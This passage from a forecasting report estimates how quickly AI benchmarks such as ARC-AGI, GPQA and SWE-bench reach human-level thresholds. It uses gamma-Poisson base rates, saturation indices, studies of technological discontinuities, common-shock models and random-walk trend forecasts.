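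The formula also assumes that the eight tests share one hazard, which is implausible for tests as different as grid puzzles and hacking challenges. If the hazards differ, the gamma distribution can describe the spread between benchmarks instead of uncertainty about a common rate. With α = 1 and β = 3, the average hazard is one fall in three years. The expected hazard for a test that has survived one year is then 0.25 per year. If it survives four more years, the expected hazard halves to 0.125, because surviving that long suggests the test is one of the more durable ones. Under a single shared rate, its age would make no difference. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate the spread, so the forecaster has to choose it or borrow it from a larger dataset.

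### Changing the rules

The next table changes one rule at a time. The last column uses the prior worth one fall in five benchmark-years.

| Rule | Falls | Benchmark-years | Raw rate per year | Rate with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 8.7 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Clock starts at release | 3 | 16.7 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Entry on the second birthday | 1 | 3.8 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Without ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
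| ARC-AGI-1 falls only within its cost limit | 3 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Threshold of 90% for every test | 3 | 10.7 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Every threshold a tenth lower | 4 | at most 8.6 | at least 0.47 | at least 0.37 |

(For the 90% row, GPQA's crossing is set at December 2025. The survey says only that the score reached 93% during that year.)

Lowering the thresholds has the largest upward effect. WebArena and OSWorld were both within about six points of the human level in March 2026, so a slightly lower threshold counts both as fallen. GPQA drops off the list because its starting score of 38.8% is more than half of the reduced threshold. Because the entry rule depends on the threshold, a forecaster who changes either one should recheck which benchmarks qualify.

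The two newer ARC tests show how much a benchmark's classification can depend on the acceptance rule. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and is too recent to include in the table. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on the public leaderboard, according to Stanford HAI. That means the benchmark fell within a year and was never resistant if the threshold is 80%, but had not yet fallen if the threshold is 85%. In the prize contest, which limits computing power, the winning score in 2025 was 24.03%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in the results of 4 December 2026, with a top score of 91.25%. By the contest results, ARC-AGI-2 was a resistant benchmark that fell within about 20 months.

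ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, was released in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects the model to the games and lets it carry notes forward). Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. The benchmark fell within six months of release if scores from OpenAI's harness count, but it has not fallen if only scores from the standard harness do. Calculating a base rate therefore requires deciding in advance which scores count.

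### Sixty language benchmarks and the age puzzle

Akhtar and colleagues studied a related question with a larger sample of 60 text-based benchmarks, which were between 1 and 114 months old. They found 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 model reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable, current leaderboards. They then added some widely cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones.

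Their outcome is saturation, which they define as the point where the top models' scores are close to the ceiling and too close together to tell apart. To measure it, they took the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ and divided the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, saturation index = e^(−R²).

The standard error uses √n in place of n, the number of questions, so that very large tests don't dominate. A benchmark counts as saturated if its index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated, 14 of them with an index of at least 0.9. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the past 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, but the difference was not statistically significant.

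The small difference is a puzzle for anyone who believes in a constant hazard. Assume that the young group has a mean age of one year. The hazard that saturates 42.9% of tests in a year is −ln(1 − 0.429), or 0.56. Left to run for six years, it would saturate 1 − e^(−0.56×6), or about 96%, where the observed figure is 54.5%. Fitting the old group instead, at an assumed age of six years, gives 0.13 a year, which would leave only 12% of the young group saturated. (These and the following figures for the two groups are this report's own calculations.)

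Chance can explain some of the difference between the groups. If each group had about 20 tests, the standard error on each percentage would be around 11 points. For chance to explain the whole difference, the figure for young tests would have to be about two standard errors too high and the figure for old tests about two standard errors too low. That is possible, but a forecaster should look for other explanations.

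One possibility is that the benchmarks are a mix of fragile and durable tests. In an extreme version, 54.5% of tests are fragile, with a hazard of about 1.5 a year, and the rest never saturate. This fits both groups exactly, but that is weak evidence because the model has two free parameters. Under this model, a test still unsaturated after two years is almost certainly durable, and its chance of saturating in the next year is 4%, compared with 43% under the constant hazard. The real split is presumably less stark, but Akhtar and colleagues do find some signs that tests differ in durability. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and tests with more questions distinguished the top models for longer. Keeping the answers private made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 tests did so.

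Durability can be hard to predict, and it can mean different things. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says GPQA has had remarkable staying power. In the table above, models passed the expert level on GPQA after 13 months, but the benchmark continued to separate good models from better ones long after that. Epoch AI argues that short, text-only, easily graded questions that experts can answer are now obsolete as a benchmark format, and expects more resistance from tests that use images, take longer, are hard to grade or go beyond what people can do. In a small trial, Epoch AI gave leading models a furniture manual and asked in which step each labelled part first appears, and the best model scored around 40%. If these categories are more durable, they deserve their own reference class, although few of them have years of results yet.

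A different explanation is that newer tests fall faster. Akhtar and colleagues assessed all 60 benchmarks at one moment, so age and release date are the same variable in their data. Only weak models were available in the older tests' early years, while strong models were available from the day the newer tests were released. If the hazard had been zero until two years before the study and 0.56 a year from then on, 67% of the old group would be saturated, only slightly more than one standard error above the observed 54.5%. Acceleration could therefore explain most of the gap even if no tests were durable.

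Independent evidence also suggests some acceleration. Dynabench published a chart in 2021 of how quickly AI was passing human performance on well-known tests, and Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* later called it hopelessly outdated because AI had advanced so fast in the few years since. In the ARC series, the first version lasted five years, the second about 20 months in its contest, and the third less than six months with OpenAI's harness, even though each was meant to be harder than the last. However, the three versions have different acceptance rules, and one series isn't enough to establish a trend. The two explanations call for opposite adjustments. A forecaster should lower the hazard for a test that has survived a while if the mix explains the pattern, but raise it for every test now standing, including old ones, if acceleration does.

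The measure itself also contributes, because the index records whether the top five models can be told apart, not whether any of them can do the tasks. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed test, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%. A hypothetical 400-question test on which the best model scores 4% and the fifth-best 3% would have an index of 0.97 despite being almost entirely unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when models cluster well below the ceiling, and add that a new kind of model may separate the scores again. Saturation, unlike a fall, can therefore be reversed. Their entry rule may also leave out old, thoroughly solved benchmarks, since developers tend to stop reporting tests that everyone has passed.

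The figure of 0.56 is a poor estimate of the hazard for a resistant benchmark because many of the 60 tests were never resistant and the outcome measured was not a fall. The comparison between the age groups is still a useful warning against extrapolating a rate from one-year-old tests over six years.

### Bursts in the older record

The largest collection of benchmark results from before the current language models was assembled by Ott and colleagues from the website Papers With Code, and covers 3,765 benchmarks up to mid-2022. They found that 22% of best-score curves stayed flat and then climbed steeply, but this is a share of a much smaller group, because only about half of the benchmarks had results from at least three dates.

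It is tempting to read that 22% as a base rate for sudden falls, but it has no time in it. A curve that burst after one year and a curve that burst after eight count the same. The measure also has no fixed threshold. To compare benchmarks, Ott and colleagues expressed each improvement as a fraction of the whole distance travelled,

r = (new best − previous best)/(final best − first result).

The final best score is known only afterwards. On a test that goes from 5% to 6% and then to 30%, the last step has r = 0.96 and looks like a breakthrough, even though the benchmark is still far from falling. Some benchmarks also contribute several curves, one for each scoring method, so the 241 bursts are not all separate events.

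The collection does show that bursts were common well before ARC-AGI-1. In language processing, large relative gains clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues tentatively link this to a boost in language capabilities at a time when many tests still had room for improvement. They also give three reasons why a curve may be flat: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or the score has hit its ceiling. Only the first fits the usual picture of a hard test that needs a new method. A base rate should exclude years in which nobody was trying, as an earlier example did by counting T from the start of serious work, but leaderboards rarely show how many people tried and failed.

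### Jumps in other technologies

A forecaster who distrusts a few years of AI data can look for a wider reference class. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier pace. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation.

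Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 and nuclear weapons in 1945, caused jumps that were large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump. On average, a trend had about 0.001 such jumps per year.

Both figures come from trends that the researchers picked because they expected to find jumps. AI Impacts describes the result as a loose upper bound on how often such jumps occur in similar trends. A case was included only if someone suggested it, it looked promising at first, and there were data. A technology that improved steadily for a century tends not to be suggested. The 32% is the share of strong candidates that passed the final test, so it is weak evidence about technology in general. The search can also miss jumps, because the researchers did not follow every trend through its whole history.

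The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a general Wikipedia list, whose editors had no interest in jumps. He read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of them big. He guessed that a third of the 12 would survive a more thorough check, which gave 4 in 50, or roughly 10%, for jumps that AI Impacts would call large and robust. The eight technologies that both studies examined lend this discount some support. Sempere considered seven of them plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three.

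Sempere measured how long each technology took to reach its first big jump. The average is 1,055 years when counted from the first mention of each technology, which implies a rate of about 0.1% a year. It falls to 88 years, or about 1% a year, if printing is left out and the count starts in 1750 or when the technology began, whichever is later. Together, these two changes raise the rate by a factor of about twelve.

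The 1% applies only to technologies that did jump, because the 88 years is an average over 11 such cases. To estimate the rate for a technology picked at random, a forecaster also has to count the censored cases. If the other 38 technologies had each gone 150 years without a big jump, the record would be 11 jumps in about 6,700 technology-years, or 0.16% a year (this report's calculation; the 150 years are illustrative). Sempere's figure for a random technology was about 0.1%, counting only the rarer jumps that were both large and robust.

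### What counts as a jump

The two studies disagree about some famous cases. AI Impacts did not find a large robust jump in book prices after the printing press arrived, because the earlier trend was too unclear. Sempere took this as a sign that its robustness test was too strict. The measured size of a jump can depend more on the curve chosen for the earlier trend than on the event itself. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. If they had been growing hyperbolically, AI Impacts puts the jump at only 11 or 13 years.

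AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest and started the deep learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, though that trend was based on two years of data. Computer chess ratings never jumped more than ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. In a discussion of Sempere's results, one critic objected that with enough hindsight almost anything looks continuous on some graph, and that the better test is whether outsiders had time to react. Others disagreed about GPT-3, which Sempere had suggested might be a discontinuity. Its performance at predicting text was close to what a known scaling law implied.

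Both sides have a point, but a benchmark forecaster can avoid much of the dispute. A question about a threshold fixes the measure in advance, so it doesn't matter whether progress looked smooth on another measure. The forecaster only has to decide which earlier scores count when calling a fall "sudden".

By the standards of AI Impacts, even the fall of ARC-AGI-1 was modest. At the contest record's earlier pace of 3.5 points a year, o3's 87.5% was about 15 years early, a moderate jump. At the general models' pace of about 1.25 points a year, it was around 65 years early and still not large. In fact, no percentage score can make a 100-year jump on a linear trend unless it had been rising by less than one point a year, because there are only 100 points to gain. (These figures are this report's own calculations.)

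### Why the yearly rates differ so much

The rate was about 0.35 falls a year for the eight benchmarks, about 0.01 for Sempere's jumping technologies and about 0.001 for the average trend at AI Impacts. The rates differ partly because the thresholds differ, since a century of progress at once is far rarer than reaching 85% on a test.

Another part comes from how benchmarks work. Their makers usually set them a little beyond what current models can do, and scores have a floor and a ceiling. Ho and colleagues note that models improve so quickly that they spend little time between the two. Steady progress will therefore carry most benchmarks past a threshold eventually, and the 0.35 includes those falls, but steady progress never produces a jump in the height of buildings or the speed of ships.

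The rate also depends on whether it is measured per year or per record. Some of the trends run for thousands of years, and in most of those years nobody set a record or perhaps even tried. AI Impacts also reports a rate of 1.4% per new data point. If a benchmark gets five new records a year, and each has that chance of being a jump, the yearly chance is 1 − 0.986⁵, or about 7%, which is around 70 times the rate per calendar year. (The calculation is this report's own, and the five records a year are an assumption.) The 7% is best treated as an illustration of how much the unit matters, since it comes from trends chosen because they looked promising, and leaderboard records come in smaller steps than records for bridge spans.

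For a question about when a benchmark will cross a threshold, the closest reference class is other resistant benchmarks, though there are few of them. The technology studies address the narrower question of how often progress on an open-ended measure departs from its trend by a wide margin. To use them in the gamma-Poisson formula, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give them. A prior with α = 1 and β = 100 has Sempere's mean of 0.01 and treats the technology record as equivalent to 100 benchmark-years, which lowers the estimate for resistant benchmarks to 0.04. A prior with α = 0.01 and β = 1 has the same mean but treats the record as equivalent to only one benchmark-year, which leaves the estimate at 0.31. The lighter weight is easier to defend because the two kinds of record define their events so differently.

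## Allowing for new methods that break several tests at once

A base rate such as 0.29 falls a year mixes falls to steady scaling with method-driven ones. A forecaster can give each kind its own term:

λ = μ + νv.

Here μ is the hazard from steady scaling, ν (the Greek letter nu) is the number of important new methods expected per year, and v is the chance that such a method breaks this particular test. If methods arrive at random at rate ν and each breaks the test with probability v, then test-breaking methods arrive at rate νv, and hazards from separate causes add up. With μ = 0.05, ν = 0.5 and v = 0.3, the hazard is 0.2, which means an 18% chance of a fall within a year. Three quarters of that hazard comes from new methods. (The worked figures in this section are this report's own calculations. They use the stated values, which are illustrative unless a source is named.)

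The extra term matters most when the trend is flat. For ARC-AGI-1, adding νv = 0.15 would have raised the trend line's estimated chance of a fall by the end of 2024 from about 0.006% to 7%.

Nuclear engineers used the same model decades ago. Atwood's *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (1980) works out the statistics for a system of identical components, such as a reactor's control rods. Each component can fail on its own at a constant rate. Shocks hit the whole system at another constant rate, and each shock makes each component fail with the same probability. These two rates and the probability correspond to μ, ν and v. Unlike a failed component, which engineers repair, a fallen benchmark stays fallen.

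### Estimating the scaling term and the arrival rate

The natural way to estimate μ is to fit a trend only to models built in the same way, which leaves out new methods. How much scale helps depends on the test. *AI Cartography* (2026) separates a general ability factor from factors specific to single benchmarks. After controlling for general ability, larger models still had a clear advantage on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but almost none on GPQA or on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Scale can still raise GPQA scores by raising general ability, so μ is not zero there, but the finding is some reason to attribute less of a reasoning test's hazard to scaling.

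A new method can also change μ for every test it doesn't break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability. On three of them, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best, with a one-off jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. In Epoch AI's trend data, the frontier on its index of many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If μ rises in proportion, a value of 0.05 becomes about 0.12.

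To estimate ν, the forecaster needs to count important methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues swapped components of a small language model one at a time and measured how much computing each change saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. They estimate that two changes account for 88% of the gain in training efficiency from 2017 to 2023, measured in logarithms: the move from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data.

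Adding the reasoning models of 2024 gives three methods in eight years, or 0.38 a year. With only three events, the 90% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.0. The estimate also depends on which methods count as "important". The rebalancing contributed a factor of only 3.7, compared with 352 for the transformer, and leaving it out lowers ν to 0.25. Because the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, some of the falls it made possible presumably came years later and looked like the result of scaling.

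### Signs that a test is vulnerable

v is the hardest of the three to estimate. People have proposed several signs that a new method could break a test, and some have better evidence than others.

One is that the test is easy for people but hard for models. If a person can do a task in seconds, models probably lack some ability that one new technique might supply. The ARC tests fit this well. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every frontier system scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). That summer, a single release, Claude Opus 5, raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 100%, though the choice of harness affects such figures.

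But the ARC tests share one maker and one design, and the eight benchmarks counted earlier show the opposite pattern. Four of them (ARC-AGI-1, WebArena, OSWorld and GAIA) consist of tasks that ordinary people can mostly do. They had one fall in 7.5 benchmark-years, or 0.13 a year. The four that require expertise had two falls in 1.2 benchmark-years, or 1.7 a year. In its analysis of a 2025 forecasting survey, Epoch AI later revised the best OSWorld score for that year from 66.3% to 72.6%, just above the human level of 72.4%. Counting that as a fall narrows the gap a little, raising the rate for the first group to about 0.28. The expert tests are also newer on average, so they faced stronger models. This sign is plausible, but data from outside the ARC series do not support it.

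The mechanism is clearer for automatic checking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so each attempt needs a quick and reliable grade. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI can learn. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where checking is easy.

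That finding is weaker support than it looks, because the comparison contains no test that is hard to check. Even WeirdML V2, the fourth measure and the one that showed no acceleration, can be scored by a program: models submit code, and the test records how accurately it classifies data. Epoch AI suggests that the limit of five attempts and the lack of tools made the difference, and notes that there was only about a year of earlier data. Wei himself observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade have agreed answers that can be checked quickly. A forecaster cannot use a feature shared by nearly every benchmark to predict which will fall first. Akhtar and colleagues also found that task format had no strong effect on saturation once they controlled for other factors.

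A third candidate is that few people have worked on the test. This fits ARC-AGI-1, where the 2024 prize contest raised the specialist record by more in six months than the previous four years had. It also fits a comparison of two other tests. Epoch AI notes that laboratories optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and that some employees have the job of raising that score. The score rose from 71.7% to 80.9% during 2025, a gain of 0.5 on the logit scale. Cybench, a security test that many forecasters expected laboratories to be reluctant to report, rose from 35% to 82%, a gain of 2.1. But nobody measured the effort behind either result, and SWE-bench Verified may have been close to its ceiling. Neglect can also delay a test's fall, because a test that nobody works on can stand for years even if it is easy to break.

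The evidence is strongest for known techniques that nobody has yet tried on the test, because researchers can change the technique while keeping the same model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes what happened when GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed its history when it grew long. Both settings already existed. With them, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder reports that the model's overall score reached 38.3% and that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings as fair. Ryan Greenblatt's 43% on ARC-AGI-1 with an ordinary GPT-4o is a similar case.

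These are experiments, but both concern ARC tests, and people are more likely to publish a technique that worked than one that failed. The sign is still useful because a forecaster can list the techniques in common use elsewhere, check which are missing from the leaderboard, and sometimes pay to try one.

### Simultaneous gains in December 2024

The term νv treats each test separately, but a single method can raise scores on many tests at once, which statisticians call a common shock. The clearest example is o3, which OpenAI presented on 20 December 2024. It raised the best scores on ARC-AGI-1, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the FrontierMath result the same day.

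| Test | Best score before | o3 preview | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, within the cost limit | 53.6% | 75.7% | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | about 2% | 25.2% | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 0.7 |

SiliconANGLE gave the SWE-bench gain as 22.8 points, but that is relative to OpenAI's own o1. A system from Amazon held the record of 55%, so the record rose by 16.7 points. Scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified also remained far short of 85%. Because a benchmark can see a large gain without falling, v in λ = μ + νv has to be the chance of a fall rather than the chance of a large gain.

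Some of the apparent shock may have come from the way OpenAI ran and reported the tests. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that when Epoch AI tested the released o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, it got a lower score than OpenAI had announced. Companies also choose which results to present. The table in Epoch AI's survey analysis has no o3 result for Cybench, OSWorld or RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. It lists RE-Bench scores of 0.60 before o3 and 0.61 after it, but the 0.61 belonged to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the small difference doesn't show that the shock missed this test. Such gaps are missing data, and a forecaster who counts only the announced gains will set v too high.

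Release schedules also cause benchmarks to fall in clusters, even without a new method. A laboratory releases a few major models a year and tests each on many benchmarks, so even steady progress arrives in batches. Correlations between scores cannot show whether a cluster came from a new method or from the release schedule. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. Much of that could reflect differences between large and small models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that frontier scores on 14 benchmarks rose together, but that the tests reached their ceilings at different times. For forecasting, the cause of a cluster matters less than the fact that several tests can fall on the same day.

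### Ten tests and one source of new methods

Life insurers have a standard model for this. *Multiple risk factor dependence structures* (2016) describes how actuaries give each member of a family a separate random lifetime and add a shared clock for accidents that could kill all of them together. Lindskog and McNeil, in *Common Poisson Shock Models*, extend the idea to insurance losses and loan defaults. For m benchmarks with the same μ and v, the chance that all of them survive t years is

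exp(−[mμ + ν(1 − (1 − v)^m)]·t).

The term (1 − v)^m is the chance that a new method breaks none of them.

With ten tests, ν = 0.5, v = 0.3 and, for simplicity, μ = 0, each test has a hazard of 0.15. If the tests fell independently, their hazards would add up to 1.5, and the chance of at least one fall in a year would be 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. If the tests face the same methods, no test can fall until a method arrives, and each method breaks at least one test with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The chance of at least one fall in a year is then 1 − e^(−0.5 × 0.97), or about 38%.

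| In one year | Independent falls | Shared methods |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of falls | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chance of at least one fall | 78% | 38% |
| Average number of falls if there is at least one | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Chance of five or more falls | 0.7% | 11% |

The forecast for any single test is the same in both columns, so a forecaster with one question can ignore the difference. It matters a great deal with ten questions, because a forecaster who assumes independence will underestimate both how many years pass without any test falling and how many tests fall together.

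### Counting clusters and updating after a fall

When falls cluster, a record of many benchmarks contains less information than the number of benchmarks suggests. In the example, the variance of the number of falls in a year is 3.6 times as large when methods are shared as when tests fall independently. Ten tests watched for a year therefore provide about as much information about the average rate as 2.8 independent tests would. Adding more tests barely helps, because even a thousand would be equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. Watching for more years does help, because more methods arrive.

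Three of the eight benchmarks counted earlier fell (leaving aside the correction to OSWorld), but o3 caused two of those falls on one day. The average fall was therefore in a cluster of (2 + 2 + 1)/3, or 5/3, falls. A rough correction divides both the falls and the benchmark-years by 5/3, leaving 1.8 falls in 5.2 benchmark-years. Dividing only the falls would wrongly lower the rate. With the earlier prior of one fall in five benchmark-years, the estimated rate moves only from 0.29 to 0.27, and its 90% range widens from 0.10–0.57 to 0.07–0.59.

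Clusters can also be used to estimate v. The obvious estimate is the average share of components that fail together, but Atwood points out that this is too high because it uses only the larger shocks. A shock that breaks only one component looks like an ordinary single failure, and a shock that breaks none leaves no trace. With ten tests and a true v of 0.1, the obvious estimate would average 0.23, and 39% of the falls that methods caused would look like the result of scaling. Atwood instead chooses v so that the model reproduces the average size of the clusters that are large enough to see.

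Causes can be hard to assign even with a full report. One report Atwood saw attributed the failure of 96 control rods to oil leaking past 96 independent seals. He did not believe in such a coincidence and assumed the reporter had missed a common cause. A single jump in AI performance can also be hard to explain. ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder, but that does not settle whether the lead came from a new technique or steady improvement.

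Seven of the counted tests existed when o3 appeared, and two of them fell. From this, Laplace's rule gives a first estimate of 1/3 for v, with a 90% range from 0.11 to 0.60. The estimate is probably too high, since o3 is the obvious example precisely because it broke tests.

When one test falls, forecasts for other tests should also change immediately. Suppose two tests each have μ = 0.05, ν = 0.5 and v = 0.3, and one of them falls for unknown reasons. The chance that a new method broke it is 0.15/0.2, or 75%. The chance that the same method will break the other test is therefore 0.75 × 0.3, or about 23%, in addition to that test's usual hazard. If a new method is known to be the cause, this chance rises to 30%.

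Once a method has broken one test, its chance of breaking another can be higher still if some methods are broader than others. Suppose half of all methods break 55% of tests and the other half break only 5%, for an average of 30%. A method that has just broken one test is probably broad, so its chance of breaking the next rises from 30% to 51%. The increase should be larger for closely related tests. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) finds that gains tend to carry over between benchmarks for the same type of reasoning. This doesn't always happen, though. In the November 2026 ARC Prize table, the model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

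The higher odds should then fade if no more tests fall. Suppose a new method has a 30% chance of being able to break a second test, and that if it can, it takes six months on average to do so. The chance that the method will still break the test drops to 14% after six months without a fall, and to 5% after a year. This assumes that people are actually trying the method on the test.

### The objection that v can be tuned to any answer

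An obvious objection is that v is based on intuition. With ν = 0.5, raising v from 0.05 to 0.8 raises the hazard from new methods from 2.5% to 40% a year, and nobody can show that either value is wrong for a benchmark that has never fallen. After ARC-AGI-1 fell, people could easily say that it had been vulnerable all along, but if it had stood for another five years, they could have said that its abstract puzzles made it unusually durable.

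The objection holds for forecasts made after the fact and for any attempt to estimate v from one test. Only the sum μ + νv affects when a single test falls, so many combinations of μ, ν and v fit equally well. A forecaster can avoid this problem by writing down v for each test on a list before the next method arrives, along with a rule for what counts as a method. The rule can't depend on which tests fell, because then every method would look powerful by definition. It could require, for example, that at least three laboratories adopt a training technique that no leading model had used before. Once a method qualifies, anyone can score each v as an ordinary probability forecast.

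The base rate also limits how far v can be adjusted. Suppose the average hazard in the reference class is 0.29, with μ = 0.14 and ν = 0.5. The average v must then be 0.3. If the forecaster gives half the tests a v of 0.45 because they look vulnerable, the other half must get 0.15. The yearly hazards are then about 0.37 and 0.22. Even that spread may be too wide, because most signs of vulnerability are weak.

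Estimates of ν, the rate at which new methods arrive, will still be slow to score. At one method every two years, a decade provides only about five arrivals. Each method can provide evidence about v on dozens of tests within months, but this evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of tests suggests, because one unusually broad method can make high values of v look justified for many tests at once.

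## Trend forecasts with wider tails and explicit jumps

The hazard models leave out a benchmark's current score, and a fitted S-curve uses the score but allows for little except more of the same. A forecaster can keep the trend and treat progress as partly random. This gives a probability distribution over scores for every future date. (The worked figures for benchmarks in this section are this report's own calculations. Their inputs are illustrative unless a source is named.)

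### A random walk with drift

Let y be the logit of the best score. In a random walk with drift, y changes each year by a fixed amount g, the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + g + n.

The shocks are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation K. Because the model is a random walk, the gain from an unusually good year is permanent, and the next forecast starts from the new level. A forecaster using an S-curve would instead expect scores to return to the curve.

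Suppose the forecaster has m past yearly steps (m no longer stands for a number of benchmarks). The natural estimate of the drift is the last logit minus the first, divided by m. The forecast for τ years ahead then has two sources of error. The estimated drift is wrong by an amount with variance K²/m, and because the same mistake recurs every year, it contributes K²τ²/m. The τ future shocks contribute K²τ. The total variance is

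K²(τ + τ²/m).

With K = 0.4 and four past steps, the standard deviation is 0.45 logits after one year, 1.1 after four and 2.0 after eight. Uncertainty about the drift accounts for a fifth of the variance after one year and two thirds after eight.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few steps, which may have varied little by chance. The forecast error divided by the estimated K and by √(τ + τ²/m) follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles the normal one in the middle but has fatter tails, especially when m is small.

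### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested these formulas on the costs of technologies. They began with 66 cost records, for products as different as transistors, solar panels, milk and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they chose a past year as a starting point, estimated the drift and noise from the five yearly changes up to that year, and forecast the logarithm of the cost for every later year on record. They then repeated this from each subsequent year. This procedure, called hindcasting, produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

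Raw forecast errors for milk and transistors are not comparable, because the yearly noise was 0.02 for milk and 0.24 for transistors. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the estimated noise and by √(τ + τ²/m). If the random walk model is right, the scaled errors follow the same t distribution for every technology and horizon, so they can all be tested together, even though most of the records were far too short to test alone.

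The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond found that autocorrelation could account for this, because if good years tend to follow good years, the shocks add up instead of cancelling. They replaced the shock n with v(t) + θ·v(t − 1), so that a share θ of each year's surprise carries over into the next year.

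Five yearly changes are too few to estimate θ for each technology, so they used one value for all technologies. Averaging the estimates from the full records gave 0.25, while choosing the value that best matched the size of the forecast errors gave 0.63. Forecasts for the same technology overlap, so their errors are not independent. To account for this, they simulated thousands of datasets with the same structure as the real one and checked whether the real errors looked typical. The errors looked typical with θ = 0.63, but the test rejected 0.25 and rejected zero even more strongly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) forecasts costs with a different model but handles the overlap in the same way, using hindcasts and simulated data.

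The success of 0.63 is partly circular, since Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match the errors. Still, a single value could easily have failed to fit all 20 horizons.

They also considered fat-tailed noise. In simulations with Student t shocks of 3 or 7 degrees of freedom, forecast errors increased mainly at short horizons, because over many years the sum of independent shocks becomes close to normal even if single shocks are not. The excess errors in the real data persisted at long horizons, so fat-tailed shocks could not be the main cause. The fat tail that comes from estimating K does persist at long horizons, because one bad estimate affects every future year.

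These results are good evidence for how uncertainty grows around a trend, but weaker evidence about resistant benchmarks, because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had clearly improved over their full records. A benchmark stuck at 5% for years would probably not have qualified. The forecast errors include the effects of several breaks in trend, although the model has no term for such breaks.

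### One benchmark under three assumptions

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 5%, the drift is 0.5 logits a year and the yearly noise is 0.4. (Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster also tended to have larger noise. Their fitted line gives noise of 0.40 for a drift of 0.5, though for log costs, not logits.) The benchmark falls if the score reaches 85% within a year.

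In logits, the score has to rise from −2.94 to 1.73, a distance of 4.68. Drift accounts for 0.5 of that, so noise must supply the other 4.18, which is more than ten standard deviations. With normal noise, the chance of a rise that large is about 1 in 10²⁵. Student t noise with 3 degrees of freedom and the same scale raises the chance to 0.09%, which is still too small for most forecasters to act on.

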